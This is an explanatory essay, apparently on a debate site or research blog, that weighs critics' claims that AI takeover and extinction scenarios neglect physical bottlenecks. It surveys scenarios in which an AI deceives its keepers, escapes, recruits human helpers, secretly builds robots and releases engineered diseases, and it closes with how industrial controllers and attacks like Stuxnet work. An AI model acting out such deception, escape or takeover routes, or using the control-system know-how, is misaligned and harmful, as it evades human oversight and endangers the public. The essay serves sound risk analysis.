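# Do AI catastrophe scenarios underrate the physical world?

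## The objection and the words it uses

An AI catastrophe scenario is a written account of how artificial intelligence could seize control of human affairs or kill everyone. Two of the best known are *AI 2027*, which the research group AI Futures published in April 2025, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares from the same year. Much of the detail in such accounts concerns software. An AI improves its own code, deceives the people in charge of it and outthinks them. Some critics accept much of this but think the authors cover the hardest step too briefly, when the AI has to build, move or destroy things.

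George Hotz, the founder of comma, which makes driver-assistance hardware, put the objection bluntly in July 2026. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), he recalls that he once read Yudkowsky and believed in a "hard takeoff", a very rapid leap from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. Then he started shipping a device about as complex as a mobile phone, and suppliers sent the wrong part or a chip warped in the oven. He concludes that "you cannot take over the world with tokens" (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). His target is *AI 2040*, a scenario that includes a picture of a data centre in the ocean, and he says he would like to watch its authors change a bicycle tyre. He grants that the hardware problems are manageable, and that machines, or some hybrid of machine and human, will probably succeed humanity in the long run. He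 spends much of the rest of the post making a political case against controls on AI, so he has reasons besides engineering to want *AI 2040* to be wrong.

Shahin Kaveh, a physicist who writes hard science fiction, posted *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* in November 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where many people take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. He complains that authors spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science of a hostile superintelligence but only two or three vague paragraphs on how it kills everyone. He thinks they have stretched the idea of hacking a computer to cover the physical world. But Kaveh always assumed that a collective of robots could outdo the best humans, and he says he has no quarrel with people who want to understand AI better before developing it much further.

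The third statement comes from a September 2026 opinion piece in Live Science by a former physicist who helped set up the University of Surrey's Institute of People-Centred Artificial Intelligence. *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* predicts that AI will probably end as an expensive disappointment. The writer still thinks it is right to worry about the theoretical dangers of a superintelligence, and expects AI-enabled cyberattacks to do serious damage. The physical argument is that AI needs electricity, cooling, specialised chips and technicians, so a machine trying to kill humanity would in most cases stop once somebody cut the power.

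The objection is older than these essays. In 2008 Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, used the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems without slow experiments. In 2023 the reporter Timothy B. Lee made a similar argument in his newsletter, Understanding AI. He wrote that a million fast AIs could design a rocket sooner than any human team, but somebody would still have to build and test it. One reader replied that engineers build new kinds of skyscraper without first seeing prototypes collapse.

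### Terms

Superintelligence here means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The definition doesn't specify what the AI can do physically. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a harm would come about, including the means each step needs. In these terms, Kaveh's objection is that the usual extinction scenario is a threat model with its last steps missing.

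An actuator is anything that turns a signal into a physical effect, such as a motor, a valve, a robot arm or a person following instructions. People count because a chatbot that persuades a technician to open a valve has the same physical effect as one that opens it directly. Physical access is the ability to direct actuators. An AI might own them, hack them, hire them or be given them by people who want work done. Hotz's line about tokens is literally correct, but it settles very little unless we know which actuators the tokens can control.

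Takeover means AI systems gain lasting control over decisions that matter, whether or not people survive. Extinction is the death of every human being, a stricter outcome than takeover or the collapse of civilisation. Kaveh uses the word more loosely when he writes of a "near-total" extinction event, which an attacker might cause with far less than it would need to find the last few million people.

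Self-sufficiency is the ability of AI systems to power, repair and replace their own hardware without human labour. A takeover does not require it, because the AI systems could leave this work to the people they ruled. An AI that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would run only until its hardware wore out.

### The five premises

Critics rarely lay the argument out in full, and few of them rely on every part of it. Put together from their various statements, it has five premises:

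1. The authors of catastrophe scenarios come mostly from software and philosophy, and take physical access for granted.
2. An AI would start with few actuators.
3. Faster thinking does little to speed up physical work.
4. Catastrophe needs large physical means.
5. AI depends on supply chains that people run, so an AI that destroyed people would destroy itself.

Critics argue most eagerly that the scenarios' authors lack the relevant expertise. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, sees little reason to think that staff at the AI companies have broad expertise in how the world works, and says that the people he calls "Doomers" know nothing about war. He too expects superintelligence eventually. Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, holds that computer scientists are not qualified to predict what happens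 to societies, according to Intelligibberish's *A Georgia Tech Researcher Says AI Apocalypse Fears Are Misplaced* (2026). Mueller goes further than most critics by also attacking the technical assumptions behind superintelligence.

This is a weak argument, because an author's training may suggest where to look for mistakes, but critics still have to find them. Critics can also be faulted for their own credentials. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, the two writers, who have spent their careers separating real environmental risks from apocalyptic ones, say outright that they have no special knowledge of AI. And some writers who take the danger seriously state the physical assumption openly. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who co-wrote *AI 2027*, does so in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He asks how long it would take to get from human-level AI to an AI that could produce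 a century of technological progress in one year, "if given independent control of resources like labs and factories". This definition leaves open how the AI would get that control.

Lee makes the fullest case that an AI would start with few actuators. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, he reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's book and finds three claims in it: that AI will surpass human intelligence, that it will gain great power over the physical world, and that nobody knows how to make it use that power well. Lee expects fast progress in intelligence and agrees that AI is hard to steer by training, but he thinks the claim about physical power is the weakest. Yudkowsky and Soares often reason from chess, where players start with equal pieces, so a small edge in skill can decide the game. A rogue AI would start far behind governments and large companies. As historical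 evidence, Lee notes that Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War but gained no significant political power from it, because states owned the uranium plants and the listening stations.

That history shows that brilliant people without resources tend to serve whoever has them. It is weaker evidence about an AI that wants power, since none of these men was trying to seize power or could run thousands of copies of himself. Lee also argues, without relying on physical limits, that people facing a rogue AI could take advice from the second-best AI, so the gap that matters is between the best AI and humans with good AI help.

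Critics mostly draw on experience of projects to argue that physical work is slow. Nautilus' *A reality check on superhuman AI*, a reply to the forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, points out that nobody can make more of one advanced product without making more of every component that goes into it. Things also have to be moved, officials have to approve plans, and people are slow. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, spent $20 million and several years just to plan its next collider. The same article accepts that AI will soon do research on itself, and that faster human thought alone would have dramatic effects. But some of the delays in its examples are physical, while others come from people needing to agree. An AI that didn't need a committee's agreement would avoid that delay, but it would still have to wait for steel to be shipped.

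Whether the premise that catastrophe needs large physical means holds depends heavily on the kind of catastrophe. For extinction, it looks plausible at first sight. The Live Science article notes that large parts of the world have only loose links to advanced AI or even to the internet, and that people there would not vanish because servers failed in rich countries. Kaveh adds that scenario authors imagine a superintelligence copying the world's supply chains overnight, or striking everywhere at once without anyone noticing its preparations. For lesser disasters, the premise looks doubtful, and some of the critics themselves reject it. The Breakthrough Journal article says that software need not be autonomous, let alone self-aware, to do terrible damage. Takeover lies somewhere in between, because a system that governs through existing institutions would use the actuators those institutions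 already have.

The last premise is about what an AI would want, while the earlier ones are about what it could do. In the Live Science version, a real superintelligence would see that it depends on humanity for the foreseeable future, and so would not destroy the industry that supports it. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, the blogger apxhard applies this reasoning even to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that cares only about making paperclips. The blogger argues that this AI should help humanity thrive, because it would risk destroying itself if it replaced everything it depends on at once.

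AI's dependence on people protects them only until AI becomes self-sufficient. Until then, it gives an AI a reason to keep its workers alive, but the AI could still rule them. The argument also assumes that the AI is wise enough to understand its own interest. The Live Science author worries most about "incomplete intelligences" with narrow goals and access to critical infrastructure, which might do harm because they lack the understanding to avoid it. Such a system could cut off its own power supply by mistake.

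The premises are that an AI starts with some of the physical means it needs, that the speed of physical work determines how long it takes to get the rest, and that its dependence on people until then gives it a reason not to kill them. An error in any of these premises changes the answer, so they need testing one at a time.

### Three conclusions

If all five premises are roughly right, a reader might conclude that catastrophe is impossible. A more modest conclusion is that it would come later than in the scenarios, or that it might come by another route and with more warning. People on both sides of the debate treat these as the same, but the conclusions call for quite different responses.

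Prakash Narayanan is one of the few critics who say "impossible" and mean it. He worked in investment banking and private equity for almost 20 years and now co-hosts the programme *AI in the AM*. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, a November 2026 debate with Liron Shapira, he put the chance of doom by mid-century at "literally zero", while expecting AI to begin improving itself within a year. His main reason is economic. Somebody has to pay for every data centre, and in a market with many players no single AI can take control of the future. That may be a good argument against one AI pulling ahead quickly, but it cannot support a probability of exactly zero over more than two decades. Narayanan himself allows a 5% chance that silicon will have replaced every human body by 2050.

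The view that catastrophe would come later is far more common. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the *International AI Safety Report*, told the Guardian that the enormous inertia of the real world will delay any complete change in society. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* relayed his remarks in January 2026.

The Live Science author thinks that AI would most likely gain control by misleading people and manipulating institutions, and would not need killer robots. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2023) argues that we would have warning before dangerous machines appeared. He takes this argument from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects less intelligent and less belligerent machines to appear long before any that could threaten everyone. Schneier still worries about catastrophe from AI and robotics because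 such systems act on the world directly.

Evidence that a takeover would be delayed does not show that it is impossible. If a takeover needed a thousand times as many robots as exist today (a figure chosen purely for illustration), the stock would have to double about ten times. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and at that rate ten doublings would take 60 years. *The industrial explosion*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, tentatively estimates that robots which build robots could double in something like a year, given current physical technology and plentiful AI labour. Ten doublings would then take about a decade. Proof that robots can never double in a month would rule out a takeover next year, but not one in ten or 60 years.

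At the end of December 2025, *AI 2027* moved its forecast for superintelligence to 2034, as The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports, and its new model gives no date for AI domination. The milestones that slipped were in automated coding, so the change has almost no bearing on factories or robots. Some readers took it as a retreat from the danger, but the forecast still gives a date for superintelligence.

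A critic who moves from "later" to "never" must also assume either that some physical limit can never be overcome or that people will use the extra years to prevent the outcome. Kaveh's essay shows how easily a writer can move from one to the other. It sets out to show that extinction is highly unrealistic within this decade and the foreseeable future, but its title extends the claim to "Probably Ever". His point that hauling material takes a long time supports the narrower claim. His point about detection could support the broader one, because an AI that people catch preparing may never finish, but only if the people who notice are able and willing to act.

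Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) argue this point most forcefully in *AI Risk Skepticism*. Their survey is not neutral, since it sorts sceptical arguments by the mistake each supposedly makes. Still, they answer the claim that superintelligence is too far off to matter by pointing out that working out how to make such systems safe may take longer than the delay lasts. That reply applies just as well to delays caused by slow factories.

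## What catastrophe scenarios say about physical action

Critics who say that scenario authors take physical access for granted are referring to a few well-known texts, so their claim can be checked. Over the years, the scenarios in these texts have gone from requiring no factories to including many.

### Scenarios that skip the factory

In a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that works out how proteins fold and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, some of which already advertised delivery within 72 hours. Someone the AI has paid or fooled mixes the delivered vials, and the contents assemble themselves into a crude machine that can build better ones. He gave a shorter version in 2022, which the blogger José Luis Ricón quotes in Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*. In that version, the AI ends up making a kind of artificial bacterium that lives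 on sunlight and air, drifts round the world, hides in people's blood and kills on a timer. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound, meaning that a powerful enough AI could do at least this well and might find something better.

The AI in this story begins with an internet connection, a commercial laboratory and one gullible helper. Everything after that depends on molecular nanotechnology, proposed machines that build objects by placing atoms or molecules precisely. Nobody has built a general-purpose machine of this kind, and experts disagree about whether anybody could. If such machines work as Yudkowsky expects, the AI doesn't need factories and the story is right to leave them out, but otherwise the plan gets no further than a beaker of protein.

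Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, developed the idea at greater length in *Superintelligence* (2014). His takeover scenario has four phases: people build an early AI that still needs their help, it becomes better than they are at improving itself, it prepares in secret, and it acts openly. During the secret phase, it might persuade its keepers to connect it to the internet. The open phase might start with a strike by weapons already spread thinly across the planet, such as tiny factories that make nerve gas. Because the weapons copy themselves, the first batch could be microscopic. Bostrom also considers an AI that gains power through politics, financial markets or hacked weapons, but suspects that this would be needlessly slow because it would proceed at the speed of human minds and bodies. He had therefore noticed the bottleneck that critics point to, and he relied on nanotechnology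 to avoid it.

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes a scenario that doesn't require nanotechnology. The AIs don't need to be smarter than people because there are so many of them. Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. The copies have no bodies, so they recruit human allies with money, lies, threats or promises of good treatment later. The allies rent servers and buy property where the AIs can work without attracting attention. The paper explains clearly how the AIs would first gain the means to act physically, but gives much less detail about what they would then build or how long the building would take.

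Kaveh's complaint about missing last steps is old, and people who take the danger seriously have made it too. Ricón, who thinks AI risk deserves attention, looked for accounts of how an AI would win and found fewer than he had expected. He writes on Nintil that authors focus on showing that advanced AI is possible and might have the wrong goals, and then often assert that it would win, citing nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement or superhuman persuasion. He counts Karnofsky's essay as one of the good exceptions. He also quotes a 2019 remark by the researcher Ben Garfinkel that the writing on AI accidents was mostly Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky's essays and a handful of shorter pieces with similar concerns.

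Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, which Lee reviewed, has a more gradual story than the one about the beaker. An AI called Sable escapes from its developer, gets money online and uses people to do its physical work. It has a virus made that causes cancer in many of the people it infects, then makes itself indispensable by helping to find treatments. Robots fill the jobs of the sick and the dead. Molecular machines appear only near the end, when Sable already has a large stock of ordinary equipment. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one illustration and expect a real AI to do something else.

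### Scenarios built around factories

In the racing branch of *AI 2027*, which ends in extinction, governments give the AI its physical means. The United States and China each set up special economic zones, where the usual regulations don't apply, and let their AIs fill them with robot factories. *AI 2027* says the bottleneck at this stage is physical, because someone has to buy, assemble and ship machines. It estimates that since America makes about a million cars a month, a company that bought and converted a tenth of the car factories might produce 100,000 robots a month. In the story, production is on track to reach a million robots a month by the middle of 2028, a rate that critics dispute.

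By early 2030 the factories have spread beyond the zones. The American and Chinese AIs have merged into one system, Consensus-1, which builds around the remaining humans for about three months and then decides they are in the way. In mid-2030 it spreads a dozen slow-acting biological weapons through major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

Kaveh takes this scenario as his main example. His figure of two or three vague paragraphs is fair for the killing, which takes up only one, but not for the build-out, which occupies more than two years of the story and, as he points out, explains why the killing happens when it does. The scenario gives a rough production rate for robots, but almost no detail about how the AI designs and tests its weapon, a dozen diseases that infect nearly everyone without symptoms.

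Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raises a different objection in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He notes that technology in the scenario advances far beyond ours in about four years, yet only the attacker seems to benefit. He argues that people in that world should have much better defences against disease than people have today. This objection would apply even if every factory in the scenario were built on time.

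*AI 2027* doesn't claim much certainty. Its website calls much of the scenario guesswork and says the writers repeatedly asked what would happen next, then scrapped the draft and started again. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, told a reporter in April 2025 that he wasn't sure what life in 2030 would look like. In The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), he imagines that even the good future has zones of robot factories, which make everything people need while their lives stay much the same. He suggests that in the bad future, the sky might be full of pollution and nobody left alive. Kokotajlo expects the factories in both futures, and the outcome depends on who controls them.

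The dates his group keeps revising are for software milestones. After postponing its forecast in December 2025, the group brought it forward again. According to Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, it said in November 2026 that an AI able to match the staff of an AI laboratory would probably arrive in 2027.

AI Futures Project describes *AI 2040*, the scenario Hotz criticizes, as a recommendation and not a prediction. Scott Alexander calls it a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the story, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The physical economy still changes enormously. A footnote, which a reader quoted because it contained a typo, says world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, or doubles about every 16 months, and would grow more without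 negotiated limits on robot production. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, describes the economy as doubling roughly every year, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. Readers may find these numbers absurd, but *AI 2040* includes treaty limits on robots, so it does not overlook their importance.

The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a world where nanotechnology doesn't work and extreme intelligence is impossible, to avoid relying on the assumptions that sceptics find hardest to accept. It first explains that nanotechnology has attracted scenario writers because an AI could build it in weeks, hide it until the final strike, kill everyone at once and then carry on without human labour. Ordinary robots are slower to build and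 easier to see, and while the AI is building them it still needs a power grid that people can destroy.

The post then gives a three-step route. First, an AI takes power in one country, ruling through human puppets. Second, it builds robots that build more robots, including humanoid ones to operate machinery designed for people. Third, it attacks everyone else with engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and swarms of drones. The author expects the second step to take around a year and names chip factories as the main difficulty.

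The post gives no calculation for that estimate, even though the robot economy must grow until it is comparable in size to the whole world economy, preferably underground and in secret. The United States produces only about a quarter of the world's output, so even an AI that had captured America would have to build a robot economy about four times the size of the American one before anyone understood what was happening. The author admits that hiding this could be difficult. Still, the post distinguishes outcomes that other scenarios conflate. An AI could rule people, or kill everybody and itself, without any robots. It needs robots of its own only if it wants to go on existing in a world without people.

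| Scenario | Physical means | Where they come from | Time allowed | Space in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 and 2022 | Made-to-order proteins, then molecular machines | Commercial laboratories and one helper | Days or weeks | A few sentences |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Self-copying weapons | The AI's own secret research | No fixed schedule | A few pages of one chapter |
| Karnofsky, 2022 | Servers, property and equipment | Human allies | No fixed schedule | A short part of an essay mostly about numbers of AIs |
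| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | A virus, robots, later molecular machines | Hired or deceived people, then a society short of workers | Long enough for robots to fill many jobs | Parts of three chapters |
| *AI 2027* | Robot factories, then biological weapons and drones | Governments | Just over two years | Several passages on factories, one paragraph on the killing |
| *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* | Robots, then diseases, nuclear weapons and drones | A captured state | About a year for the robots | Most of a short post |
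| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | A robot economy under treaty limits | Governments and companies | The 2030s | Part of the economic model |

The criticism that authors take physical access for granted best fits the first two rows. Karnofsky and later authors explain how an AI gets its actuators, usually by having people supply them. They are weaker on how long things take, and any numbers they give tend to be round, with little calculation behind them.

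### What the research leaves out

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, examined what peer-reviewed work on AI and existential risk assumes. In September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers that mention AI together with terms such as "existential risk" or "human extinction". They found 233 entries, or 188 without duplicates. They narrowed these to 110 after reading the abstracts and to 81 after reading the full papers. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the 81 papers, using a shared coding sheet.

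They asked, among other things, which material, institutional and economic conditions the papers discuss, and found it "striking" that almost none covered any of them adequately. Most described AI as a stand-alone agent whose abilities keep growing. The main exception on physical conditions was a paper by David Thorstad, who argues that improvements in AI will run into limits on resources and on how small and dense transistors can get.

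The review supports the critics less directly than it might seem to, because Bareis and colleagues use "infrastructure" to mean what AI development depends on, such as chips, training data and server farms. They were not asking how a hostile AI would obtain robots or pathogens. The topics they say the literature ignores include trade wars over chips, financial bubbles, inflation and the costs of climate change, none of which would help estimate how fast a robot factory can copy itself. They give no count of the papers that discuss hardware, so "almost no" is a judgement. They also left out books and blogs, which they acknowledge dominate the debate and where most of the scenarios in the table appeared.

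They are hardly neutral either, since they want policymakers to treat these futures as "wishful worries" and attend to present harms. But the pattern they describe appears in later work. Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), who teach at two business schools in Tunis, draw on Bostrom, *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their abstract is about machines' growing cognitive power and hypothetical IQs.

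A more useful version of the complaint comes from two people who think explosive progress in AI is plausible, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) begins with a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thinks a large population of superhuman AIs would probably have molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel close to the speed of light within a year or two. Denain and Ho split the argument behind such forecasts into two claims. The first, which they find quite plausible, is that AIs will improve very quickly once they do all AI research. The second is that enough brilliant AI workers could then build almost anything in a couple of years. They say people have studied how good AIs may become, but rarely how hard any particular technology is to build.

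They propose that some researchers try the following:

1. Choose one technology and define it concretely. Their example is a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State what the AIs are like. They might, for instance, be able to replace any remote worker while each running on one H100, a chip common in data centres. A fuller version would specify how many AIs there are, how fast they run and which actuators they control.
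3. Estimate how long those AIs would need to develop the technology, or what resources it would take.

The second step is useful because a researcher can change it and see how the result changes. If AIs that think 100 times faster get the probe only slightly sooner, thinking was not the main cause of the delay.

Denain and Ho consider whether somebody has done this already. Economists have modelled how AI might raise output, but nobody can tell from an output figure when a particular weapon will become possible. Others point to fruit flies, whose populations can double in days, to show that physical things can multiply fast. Denain and Ho accept that this proves fast growth is possible, but doubt that we can learn much about AI from it. Engineers and physicists have worked out detailed designs for future technologies. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, for example, took a published design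 for a self-copying probe and argued that humanity could within decades launch a project to colonise the reachable universe. Such work usually leaves out AI. Denain and Ho can name only one public example that combines a detailed design with AI, Damon Binder's study of energy production after human-level AI. He designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in a matter of weeks.

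"Only one" is a strong claim that depends on how narrowly they define the work. Forethought's estimate for robots that build robots also assumes plentiful AI labour, though it covers industry as a whole rather than a single technology. Even the car factory calculation in *AI 2027* is a rough attempt at the third step. The scenario's treatment of biological weapons, however, stops at the first step.

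### What the authors' training can tell us

The biographical part of the first premise is mostly true. Bostrom is a philosopher, though he also studied physics and computational neuroscience. Yudkowsky is self-taught, and Soares was a software engineer. Karnofsky worked at a hedge fund and then evaluated charities. Kokotajlo studied philosophy before he worked at OpenAI. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists him as one of that scenario's six authors, with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. Lifland is a forecaster, Dean studied computer science, and Greenblatt researches how to keep AI systems under control. None of the authors whose careers are described here came from manufacturing.

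But the people who model industry also have backgrounds in theory rather than manufacturing. Binder is a theoretical physicist. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's essay on the industrial explosion, studied physics and philosophy. Armstrong trained in mathematics and Sandberg in computational neuroscience. Disqualifying theorists from judging how fast machines can multiply would rule out much of the serious work on the question, including work that a critic might want to cite.

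Critics also disagree about which experts are missing. Hotz wants people who have dealt with suppliers. Bareis and colleagues find that computer scientists and some analytical philosophers dominate the field, and want to hear more from the social sciences and humanities. The Breakthrough Journal writers offer their own expertise in how technologies spread in the real world, as opposed to "the frictionless environments of spreadsheets". Physicists have also joined in, some with misgivings. Douglas Natelson begins *Artificial intelligence, extrapolation, and physical constraints* (2024) by warning readers about the familiar type of arrogant physicist who lectures other fields, and says they may dismiss his views.

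People who have spent their lives with software are used to copying a finished product at almost no cost, and they may not think about who makes physical parts such as bearings. That is a good reason to reread their passages about factories. But whether the car-factory estimate is correct depends on how many robots converted car plants can make, not on the background of the person who calculated it.

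Denain and Ho cite Konstantin Tsiolkovsky as someone who got a distant technology right. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket reached space, he calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. He was a largely self-taught provincial schoolteacher, and anyone who dismissed him for his lack of training would have missed a sound equation that they could have checked. Denain and Ho admit that they picked their successes to make a point, and that the failures might look much worse. Of the 81 papers in the Karlsruhe review, the one that the reviewers single out for its attention to hardware limits is also by a philosopher, Thorstad.

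An author's training matters more when the author doesn't show the reasoning behind a claim. The claim that chip factories and robots would take "around 1 year" comes with no calculation to check, so readers can only ask whether the author would know. Marcus draws a similar line in his post about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic and warned that humanity might not survive the next five years. Coxon had worked at two AI companies for about three years, so Marcus trusts him on what people there think. He doesn't extend that trust to matters outside Coxon's experience, where Coxon needs an argument like anybody else.

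### The chess comparison

If defenders of the scenarios are right, most of this detail is unnecessary. They say a scenario illustrates one route out of many, so finding a fault in it shows only that the AI would take a different one. Yudkowsky calls the idea behind this Vingean uncertainty, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Someone who plays AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves, because anyone who could predict every move would be as good as AlphaGo. The same reasoning, applied to chess, explains why Yudkowsky and Soares don't feel obliged to say exactly how an AI would defeat humanity.

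The reply is right that a specific story is always less likely than the general claim that some such story will come true, so ruling out one virus or one robot factory removes only a little of the risk. For the same reason, readers shouldn't find a scenario more convincing because it is detailed. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, recalls an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which many people judged it more likely that a woman called Linda was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller, which is impossible. Critics who ask for more engineering detail are therefore asking for scenarios that are each less probable. They should still ask, because people need the details to find out whether a route to catastrophe requires something that doesn't exist.

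Kaveh rejects the comparison with chess. He says you can be certain that a sufficiently better chess player will beat you, even if you can't guess how, and he thinks people in AI safety wrongly carry this certainty over to the physical world. Chess players can see the whole board, and they can make a move as soon as they think of it, without needing materials or supply chains. In a war or an industrial build-out, a move may need a million tonnes of steel, and it may fail for reasons that nobody could have worked out in advance.

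That is a good objection to certainty, but weaker evidence that the AI would lose, because humans face the same friction and would also be guessing. Lee's point about unequal starting positions is stronger than Kaveh's about the board because it holds even in chess. A grandmaster with only a king and one pawn will lose to a competent amateur with a full set of pieces.

Denain and Ho answer the comparison differently in an essay for Epoch AI. They agree with its defenders that nobody can model a superintelligence in detail, and propose modeling something weaker, a billion AIs that are each at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. If researchers could show that these AIs would build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion cleverer ones surely could too, and nobody would need to predict how. If the billion AIs would probably fail, a superintelligence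 might still succeed. But the two sides would then know what they disagree about, and a defender would have to say which extra ability makes the difference.

Ricón goes further and doubts that an AI's moves would be so unpredictable. The usual example is air conditioning, which nobody in the tenth century would have thought of as a way to cool a room. He argues on Nintil that this example depends on physics people didn't know then, whereas we roughly know the laws of physics now. We can also guess the broad outline of what an AI would do. It would try to get resources and protect itself, at first by hacking, bribing and impersonating people over the internet, and later by finding ways to give people orders and perhaps by building robots. The details might still look alien to us, and he thinks it wise to expect some surprises.

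He adds that the danger depends on the AI's surroundings. A small data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, however clever its software, and one in seventeenth-century London might not do much better. But an AI today can rent computers from companies that barely know their customers, and deal with people who are used to working with colleagues they have only seen on a screen.

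## Acting through computer networks and through people

Whether an AI would start with few actuators depends on how much it could do with other people's machines, and with other people. Critics who say it would start with few are mostly counting the ones it would own. They are right that an AI in a data centre owns none, but most people who open valves or drive lorries for a living don't own them either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a robot body as only one channel of influence among several, and argues that the physical consequences depend on what those channels allow.

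### From a computer to a valve

An industrial control system is the set of computers that run a physical plant such as a power station, a pumping station or a production line. Suppose a water company wants to keep a tank half full. A sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller, a small, rugged computer wired to the equipment. The controller compares the reading with the target many times a second and sends a signal that opens or closes a valve. An operator watches the level on a screen and can change the target. Engineers use another computer to rewrite the controller's program. In a power grid, the signal operates a circuit breaker, a large switch that cuts off a line.

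Anyone who takes over the operator's screen or the engineers' computer can therefore move the valve. Many controllers carry out any correctly formed command without checking who sent it, because their designers assumed that only trusted machines would be on the network.

Companies try to keep that assumption true by isolating the control network. The strictest form is an air gap, with no connection to any other network. More often, a gateway between the plant and the office lets only certain traffic through. If an intruder gets past it, workers can still override the controller manually by turning a wheel on the valve or flipping a switch that cuts the controller out. Many plants also have safety devices that no network can reach, such as a spring-loaded valve that opens when the pressure gets too high.

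An intruder who controls a plant's office network has emails, invoices and passwords, but may have no route to the controllers that run the machinery. The break-in can still stop the plant. In May 2021 criminals locked office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the American East Coast, and the company shut the pipeline down for about five days as a precaution. The criminals caused the shutdown but couldn't have operated the pumps themselves.

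An intruder who reaches a plant's controllers still has to know which commands will cause damage. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) draws on a review by the security company Kaspersky of about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder overrode valves in the refrigeration system, and liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Sending such commands is easy, but knowing which ones will ruin a compressor takes some refrigeration engineering. The people who wrote ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, apparently lacked such knowledge. They had barely started on the code that would interfere with the water, and a mistake elsewhere made the malware delete itself.

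Help Net Security concludes that a shortage of engineering knowledge has kept destructive attacks rare for 20 years. This counts against the critics' argument, since a superintelligence would have plenty of engineering knowledge. But it wouldn't start out knowing the details of a particular plant, such as how the valves are numbered. Those are written in the plant's drawings or known only to its staff, so an AI would have to steal the drawings, question the staff or watch the plant run.

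Attackers don't always need much skill to cause a nuisance on a large scale. In late July 2026, intruders disrupted water utilities in more than 30 Minnesota communities by attacking their controllers, according to Smart Industry's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*. Investigators suspect the intruders were Iranian. The use of AI-generated code mentioned in the headline was in separate intrusions, and breaking into a controller falls far short of wrecking what it runs.

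### Stuxnet and the attacks on Ukraine's grid

The best-known program to have destroyed machinery is Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010. Most analysts believe that the United States and Israel wrote it to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium. The control network there was not connected to outside networks, so the code travelled on removable drives. Once it reached the right controllers, it changed the centrifuges' speed while the operators' screens showed recordings of normal readings.

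The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet broke about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those at the plant. Iran replaced them within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. The preparation took years, with work on an early version under way by 2005. *The New York Times* reported in 2011 that Israel had tested the code on real centrifuges of the same type. In 2019 the journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported that an engineer working for Dutch intelligence had gathered information inside Natanz and helped get the code in. If they are right, the attack needed a person inside the plant as well as software.

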